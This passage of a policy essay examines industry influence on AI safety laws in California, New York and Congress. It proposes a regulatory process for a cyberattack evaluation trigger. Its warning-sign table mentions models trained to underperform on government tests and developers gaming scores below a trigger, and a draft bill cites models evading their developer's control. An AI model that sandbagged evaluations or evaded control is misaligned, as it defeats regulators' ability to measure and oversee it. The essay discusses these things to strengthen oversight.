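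Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives a reason for nearly every concession. According to the overview, the amendments removed the regulator because people had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", and the pricing rule because start-ups and larger companies had warned of side effects. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had a motive to make the concessions look harmless. But the amendments also tightened the bill in places, adding binding rules for auditors, fines for auditors who lied, and a duty to publish safety protocols that developers previously had to send only to the regulator.

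Organizations other than frontier developers also sought changes. A week before the amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which publish or host open software and models, wrote to ask for changes to protect open-source developers. The August text exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model.

The developers disagreed with one another. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright and argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. It requested no changes to the wording, so there are no proposed edits to compare with the bill's text. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta said it would discourage companies from releasing open models. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto even after the amendments.

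The limit on fines was probably the concession that harmed the public most. Under the amended bill, the state could not have fined a company for a reckless safety protocol until somebody had been hurt or was about to be. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so officials would enforce the wrong ones. A company that simply wanted to do as it liked would say the same, but Anthropic also asked for its safety protocol to count against it in court after a catastrophe, which a company seeking only to escape responsibility would not do.

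In Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, Wiener says that he accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Companies therefore almost certainly changed the bill. The amendments are unlikely to amount to capture, because the sponsors explained them, other groups wanted some of them, and the main duties survived.

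Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is harder to judge. He wrote that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which puts its main duties on an even smaller group of companies. That makes his stated reason look weak, although he had also asked for better evidence and had received an expert report before he signed SB 53.

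Industry put heavy pressure on Newsom. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. But eight Democratic members of Congress from California also urged a veto, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the August amendments but still found "substantial problems". A veto can be a form of capture, but the published evidence supports that conclusion here only with low confidence.

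### SB 53: the missing audits

SB 53 is a better test because it can be compared with an independent report that Newsom commissioned. After the veto he asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. The group was not perfectly independent. One of the three, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised Wiener's earlier bill, and her institute takes money from companies including Google and IBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Any bias this caused probably favoured the industry, so places where the law is weaker than the report are even better evidence of capture.

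Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill further, adding audits and lowering the threshold for a reportable catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Most of the changes that weakened it came between 29 August and 5 September.

| | Expert report, June | Bill in July | Final law |
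|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment is "essential" | Independent audits every year from 2030 | No audits; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Companies covered | Caution about thresholds based on a company's size | Heavy computing use and revenue above $100 million | Full duties only above $500 million; lighter ones for smaller frontier developers |
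| Changing the scope | Thresholds should be easy to update | The attorney general could change them | A state department advises the legislature |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for safety risks |
| Theft of a model | Compulsory incident reports by developers | Report any theft | Report it only if it causes death or injury |

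The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in September that the Assembly had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee listed only business associations as opponents, so its explanation is unusually direct evidence that industry caused the changes.

Several of the changes also match requests in a letter that the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups sent in July. Legislators took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, stopped the attorney general from redefining who was covered, and let companies use their existing model reports instead of writing new ones, all as the groups had asked. The groups did not get a 60-day period to correct violations, and they still thought the maximum fine was excessive after legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million.

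Two of the changes don't fit this pattern. The trade groups had opposed thresholds based on company size, pointing out that a small company can build a dangerous model, yet the final law raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had taken the $100 million figure from a proposal by Anthropic but did not say who wanted the higher one. The increase makes it easier for newer companies to enter the market.

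The trade groups' letter also did not ask for the removal of audits, because the committee had not yet added them. The committee had already answered the strongest argument against audits, a shortage of qualified auditors, by delaying the requirement until 2030. Nobody in the Capitol has claimed credit for deleting the audit requirement. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who was involved in particular edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." His communications director had said only that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

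Much of the lobbying took place privately in Wiener's office, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* relays a Politico report that legislators, partly at the industry's request, had reduced the detail companies must disclose. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which made the August cuts, deliberates in secret on which bills may proceed.

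Project Liberty (2025) reports that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and that most companies then stayed neutral. Anthropic supported the bill and said it would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic, but it would bind rivals that had been less careful. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The law lets a state office accept federal rules instead, but only if they are at least as strict, and it doesn't mention the Code.

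Senator Scott Wiener defended the result by arguing that a "very light touch" bill could protect the public without stifling innovation. His office's press release also said that the bill created a level playing field by turning the companies' voluntary promises into law. The alternative may have been another veto, which would have left the public without the bill's protections.

Business opposition almost certainly weakened SB 53. Two of the changes, the removal of audits and the narrower duty to report theft, probably left the public worse off. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told San Francisco Public Press that theft of a model should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, added that a thief with full control of a model could train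 away its safeguards. Those two changes look like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, though confidence in this is moderate because it is still unknown who asked for them. The law as a whole does not look like weak capture, because it put into force the report's main ideas on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and Californians are better off with it than without it.

### The RAISE Act: concessions borrowed from another state

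New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 12 June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session, and Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to demand a complete rewrite.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening proposal was almost word for word SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, negotiated some of their provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

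| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the law defines a large developer | By its use of computing power | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
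| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to write further rules | None to redefine who is covered | Limited | Broad, for the Department of Financial Services |

Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* is the source for the reduced fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains the new definition of a large developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains the department's powers.

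This case shows a gap in the matching step. An auditor who checked only letters to Hochul might find few requests for a $1 million fine, because the figure came from the Californian text, which business groups had helped weaken in Sacramento months earlier. If a rule borrows wording from another government, the auditor has to trace that wording to its source.

Hochul gave a public reason, writing that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a fair objection to the ban on releasing dangerous models, since legislators had not precisely defined an unreasonable risk, but it does not explain why the fines fell by 90%. Matching California also has the benefit of sparing companies from following two sets of rules. But New York kept its own 72-hour deadline, so the two states' rules still differ.

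Companies' positions differed here too. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law that Hochul signed, but Leading the Future, a political spending group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, announced plans to campaign against Bores. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

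The text moved toward what the industry wanted, and industry pressure probably contributed. It is very uncertain whether this amounts to capture. No independent report set a benchmark for New York's law, and the bill as first passed is a weak substitute because companies had lobbied over that version too. The state Senate approved the amendments 58 to 1, the same vote as on the original bill, but senators may have been content with the changes or may only have preferred a weaker law to a veto.

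New York also ended up with a department that has broad power to write rules for frontier developers, something California had given up. A strict department could repair much of the damage, so the next audit should cover the department's first regulations.

### Following the money

Since nobody had to log the meetings behind these bills, the auditor has to rely on lobbying and campaign reports. Organisations that lobby in California report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they worked on. New York's lobbyists report every two months. These filings can show that a company lobbied on SB 53 during the quarter when the audit requirement was dropped, but they don't record which sentence it wanted removed.

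Campaign filings list donors and the amounts they gave. Super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, must disclose their donors. Leading the Future said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Since two sides of the industry are spending against each other, a total for "AI money" is a poor guide to the direction of the pressure.

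The timing of a political donation matters more than its size. A donation made after a vote can't have changed the text, although a campaign against a bill's sponsor may deter legislators elsewhere. Before Newsom decided on SB 53, the head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told the Sacramento Bee that the governor "needs money from the tech industry". Newsom signed the bill, so either it had already become mild enough for his donors or their money mattered less than critics assumed.

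A legislature could make much of this investigation unnecessary by publishing, with each late amendment, who asked for it and why the sponsor agreed. Calvin's list for SB 1047 came close to this in about two pages.

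## A worked process for one AI safety rule

Suppose Congress tells an agency to write the cyberattack rule and requires developers to get an outside evaluation before releasing any model that does well enough on a hacking test. The agency has to choose the test result that triggers this requirement. Suppose the law also lets the agency demand records and test models itself, because otherwise it would have only what developers chose to send.

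The timetable counts weeks from the day the agency starts work.

| Weeks | Step | Choice | Rejected alternative | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | State the questions | Publish a list that separates facts from choices | An open request for views | Developers would also answer how much danger to accept |
| 3–9 | Demand data | Order every frontier developer to report every test attempt | Voluntary requests | A company could send only flattering results |
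| 4–14 | Run government tests | Repeat one attack on each model with its safeguards off | Developers' own scores | Each developer tests differently |
| 16 | Publish a technical paper | Give the results and three possible triggers | Waiting for the proposed rule | Officials have usually settled the text by then |
| 18–27 | Convene a committee | 15 members advise on facts, by 10 votes | Negotiated rulemaking | One developer could block agreement |
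| 20–28 | Hold company sessions | See each developer separately, then all of them with their critics | Workshops for companies alone | Nobody else could challenge a misleading claim |
| 44 | Propose the rule | Name whoever supplied any of the wording | An unattributed text | Readers could not tell whose definition it was |
| 44–53 | Take comments | Allow 60 days and publish the test code, minus the attack steps | 30 days | Outsiders need time to rerun the test |
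| 74 | Decide | Explain each change and say who asked for it | One general reply to all comments | A concession would be easy to hide |
| 135 | Review | Use an outside auditor, such as GAO | A review by the agency | It would be judging its own work |

The agency would finish in 74 weeks, less than half the time the EPA's more substantial rules took on average. This schedule is optimistic because it assumes that the agency already employs people who can run the tests and that no developer goes to court over the data order. The two White House reviews could take 26 of those weeks, 13 before the proposal and 13 before the final rule. A major rule then has to wait 60 days before it takes effect, in week 83, and the review of the rule comes a year after that. The test should expire a year after that review, which leaves time to replace it.

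Some of the work has to start early. The official opens the meeting log on the first day. She begins the committee's paperwork in week 3 so that the charter is ready by week 18. Before sending the data order, she calls engineers at each company to find out what records they keep.

### Choosing the trigger

The data order covers every hacking test a developer has run in the past 18 months, including tests on unreleased models and tests it abandoned partway. A senior executive must certify that the answer is complete. The agency also asks how long past outside evaluations took and what they cost, since the rule would impose that burden.

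Government testers then run the same simulated attack 50 times on each model. Ten attempts would cost less but leave the model's true success rate very uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. With 15 successes in 50 attempts, the interval would narrow to 18% to 45%.

The technical paper shows how often each possible trigger would catch models of different ability:

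| The model's true success rate | Trigger: 1 success in 50 | Trigger: 5 in 50 | Trigger: 25 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 92% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 30% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Under 1% |

A trigger of 25 successes in 50 attempts would almost never catch a model that succeeds three times in ten, and an attacker with that model could keep trying until it worked. The agency should set the trigger at one success in 50. Some fairly harmless models would reach it by luck, but they would only face an unnecessary evaluation. If reaching the trigger led to a ban on release instead, a mistake would harm the developer far more, and a higher trigger might be right.

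The committee can check this arithmetic and say whether the simulated network resembles a real one. The agency picks the trigger itself and also has to define "release". A rule that counted only public launches would miss a model that the developer's staff and selected partners had already been using for months.

### Fifteen seats and ten votes

Four of the committee's 15 seats go to frontier developers, including one that publishes open-weight models. The other 11 go to three researchers who design AI tests, two security researchers, two statisticians, and one person each from a hospital, a power company, a consumer group and a state regulator.

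A recommendation needs votes from 10 of the 15 members, so the four developers can't pass one alone. They can't block one alone either. Blocking takes six votes, so they would need two other members to join them.

| Committee | Votes developers need from others to pass advice | Votes they need from others to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 developers, 10 votes needed | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| 6 developers, 10 votes needed | 4 of 9 | None |
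| 4 developers and 3 funded members who vote with them, 10 votes needed | 3 of 8 | None |
| 4 developers, 8 votes needed | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| 4 developers, unanimity needed | 11 of 11 | None, and one developer is enough |

If developers held six seats, they could veto a recommendation by voting together, because the other nine members could not reach 10 votes. Four developers could have the same veto, less visibly, if three independent members had company funding. For example, if all eight unfunded members supported a recommendation and all four developers opposed it, two no votes from the three funded members would defeat it.

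If each funded member were equally likely to vote either way, the developers would get their way half the time. Among FDA advisers, someone otherwise equally likely to vote either way had about a 60% chance of favouring the company under review if they had ties only to that company, and an 83% chance if they sat on its advisory board. At those rates, the developers would get their way 65% or 92% of the time. The calculation shows how a modest bias in three people can matter, but it assumes that members decide independently, and votes on drugs may be a poor guide to votes on AI tests.

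The agency should therefore allow at most one voting member outside the developers' seats to have company funding. Others with funding could speak but not vote. The agency also needs an alternate for every independent seat, because if two independent members missed a meeting, only nine would be left and the developers could block anything.

Letting developers vote has one advantage over only letting them speak. If three accept a test and the fourth rejects it, the agency learns something about the fourth's objection. The agency would publish every vote by name, along with a second count that excludes the developers. If it can't find enough independent members, it should take away the developers' votes.

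### A log entry and a conflict declaration

This is an invented entry in the meeting log. The agency would publish the first four rows in its monthly log and the rest with the proposed rule.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Date and place | 12 May, video call, 50 minutes |
| Who asked for the meeting | The agency |
| Present | Two government testers; three engineers and a lawyer from Developer A |
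| Subject | Why a model solved more Hard tasks than Medium ones |
| Facts the company gave | Six Medium tasks needed a software tool that the testers had not installed |
| Opinions the company gave | The trigger should be 5 successes in 50, because one could be luck |
| Wording the company offered | A definition of "attempt" that leaves out runs the developer stops early |
| Documents | Records of the six tasks; the public copy omits the attack steps |
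| What the agency did next | Installed the tool and reran the tasks; the model solved four |

The company was right about the tool, and the log records how the agency checked. The definition of "attempt" would let a developer stay below the trigger by stopping any run that was about to succeed, though it looks just as technical. Anyone reading the log could spot this loophole before the rule became final.

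The conflict declaration asks separate questions about each kind of tie, because FDA advisers disclosed only what their form asked for. This example is also invented:

| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Seat | Researcher who designs AI tests |
| Pay from any frontier developer in the past three years | $18,000 from Developer B for testing a model; ended in March |
| Shares or options, including a spouse's | None |
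| Free or discounted computing power | $60,000 of credit from Developer C, still in use |
| Job offers or approaches in the past year | Developer A approached her in January; she declined |
| Nonprofits she helps to run, and their largest donors | One; its largest donor is a foundation with shares in Developer B |
| The agency's decision | Company-funded. She may speak, and her alternate votes |

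Federal financial disclosure forms for committee members are normally confidential, so the agency would have to use this form as well and make its publication a condition of taking the seat.

### A fast track that expires

Seventy-four weeks is too long if a developer is about to release a model that can do serious damage. American agencies may skip notice and comment when they have good cause, though a court can later rule that they lacked it.

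The fast track would start only if a government test or a confirmed incident showed the danger, and the head of the agency would have to publish written reasons within five days. The emergency rule would take effect at once and lapse after 52 weeks, with no renewal. It would also serve as the proposed rule, so comments would open the same day. The agency would run its tests, committee and company sessions in the first 28 weeks, as in the ordinary timetable. It would then have eight weeks to answer comments and 13 for the White House review, so it could finish the permanent rule in week 49. American workplace law gives OSHA six months to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one, but an AI agency on that schedule would have to drop its own tests or its committee.

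Developers would have to use the same procedure to request an urgent relaxation of the rule. Otherwise a company could claim that a foreign rival was about to overtake it and get the trigger raised without anyone else commenting.

The legal definition of an emergency matters a great deal, and one developer has already offered Congress one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had been making openly since June. Politico noted that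 the language resembled California's laws, so Anthropic did not invent the thresholds.

A narrow definition has a legitimate purpose, because an official could use a vague power to punish a company that the White House disliked. But "imminent" is hard to prove about a model that nobody outside the company has used. Under the design here, a successful attack in a government test would be enough.

### Signs that the process is failing

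| Warning sign | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows ten company meetings for each one with anybody else | Officials are hearing one side | Call hospitals and security researchers before drafting any further |
| Developers report lower scores than government testers get from the same models | Easier test conditions, or models trained to do badly | Publish both scores and apply the government's |
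| Scores pile up just below the trigger | Developers are aiming at the test | Switch to tasks that the agency has kept secret |
| The committee debates how strict the rule should be | Members have gone beyond the charter | The federal officer ends the discussion and notes it in the minutes |
| A new draft exempts more models, without a published reason | A private request | Name who asked, and justify the change or undo it |
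| Independent seats stay empty | Too few people are free of company ties | Postpone votes and pay members properly |
| Every model reaches the trigger, or none does | The test no longer separates dangerous models from others | Bring the review forward |

The official can spot most of these from records the process already produces. Scores just below the trigger are the hardest to interpret, because the developer may have made its model safer rather than gamed the test. Rerunning the test with unpublished tasks would help the official tell which happened, as would reports from outside evaluators who had looked at how the developer trained the model.

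The review in week 135 should examine the rule's results as well as look for signs of company influence. The auditor would count how many models reached the trigger and how often an outside evaluation led a developer to delay or change a release. It would also check whether any model below the trigger was later involved in an attack. One such case would be a reason to change the test, even if everyone had followed the procedure.

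### Three proposals in Congress

No federal agency could run this process yet, because Congress has not passed the law behind it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as reported by Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three proposals now deal with frontier models in detail:

- the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, who published a summary of a revised version in November;
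- the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In the table, "July" marks provisions of the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced that month. A dash means that neither the sponsors' announcements nor Hashim and colleagues describe the provision, though the bill's full text may contain one.

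| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises the regulator | Anyone who comments on its rules (July) | – | – |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations that the regulator licenses (July) | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | A safety framework, but no binding federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | Compliance with the government's safety standards |
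| What developers must report or publish | Model cards, which describe a model and its tests, and incident reports (July) | – | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Conflict rules for testers | The regulator must write them (July) | – | Ordinary federal ethics law, if the evaluators are government employees |
| What is missing | Protection for whistleblowers (July) | – | Speed: most measures wait 18 months |

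On testing, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the worked design. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a narrow definition of "release" would not leave internally used models untested. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may adopt its views or hope for a job there, so the agency should rotate them between developers and bar them from deciding whether a particular model has reached the trigger.

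The other two bills rely on independent testers, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. That condition would not have fixed the pollution audits in Gujarat, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client even when the fee is fixed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required the regulator to write conflict-of-interest and funding rules for testers, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Whether those rules would solve the problem depends on what the regulator wrote.

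One solution would be an independent body between developers and testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that companies still select the vendors that do outside assessments of their AI, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators independently. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government could also do the testing itself, since there are only about five developers to cover. Khan was criticising a plan that OpenAI published in June, under which an evaluator could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. The worked rule should bar release until the evaluation is finished, and give the evaluator a deadline so that the wait can't go on indefinitely.

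The MONITOR Act would make the trigger less important, because every advanced model would need approval. The regulator would still have to define "advanced", and developers would press for a narrow definition, as they would for a high trigger.

The bills also differ in how much time they give the regulator. The July FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, including those on developers' safety frameworks and on licensing testers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Two full White House reviews would use up all 180 days, so the regulator would have no time to test anything and would probably start from the developers' own frameworks. The SAFE AI Act's 18 months is about 78 weeks, slightly longer than the worked timetable, so the delay that Hashim and colleagues criticise is roughly what a careful process needs. In the meantime,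 the Commerce Secretary could use the bill's emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) provides for due process but gives no expiry date for such an order.

At least two of the bills are weak on political independence. The July FRONTIER Act gave the rulemaking power to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, and the SAFE AI Act lets the Commerce Secretary block releases. The White House reportedly put pressure on the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in 2026, so it would be sensible to add a fixed term for the head of the regulator to either bill.

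ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. According to the more precise account in *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would have created a confidential channel that anybody could use, including a developer's employees, but would not have stopped the company from firing employees who used it.

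Hashim and colleagues describe no limit on developers' committee seats and no duty to log meetings before a rule is proposed in any of the three proposals. A regulator could adopt a seat limit and a meeting log on its own, but its next head could drop them. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and could then add a cap on developers' votes, a monthly meeting log, a public conflict-of-interest form and an expiry date for every test.
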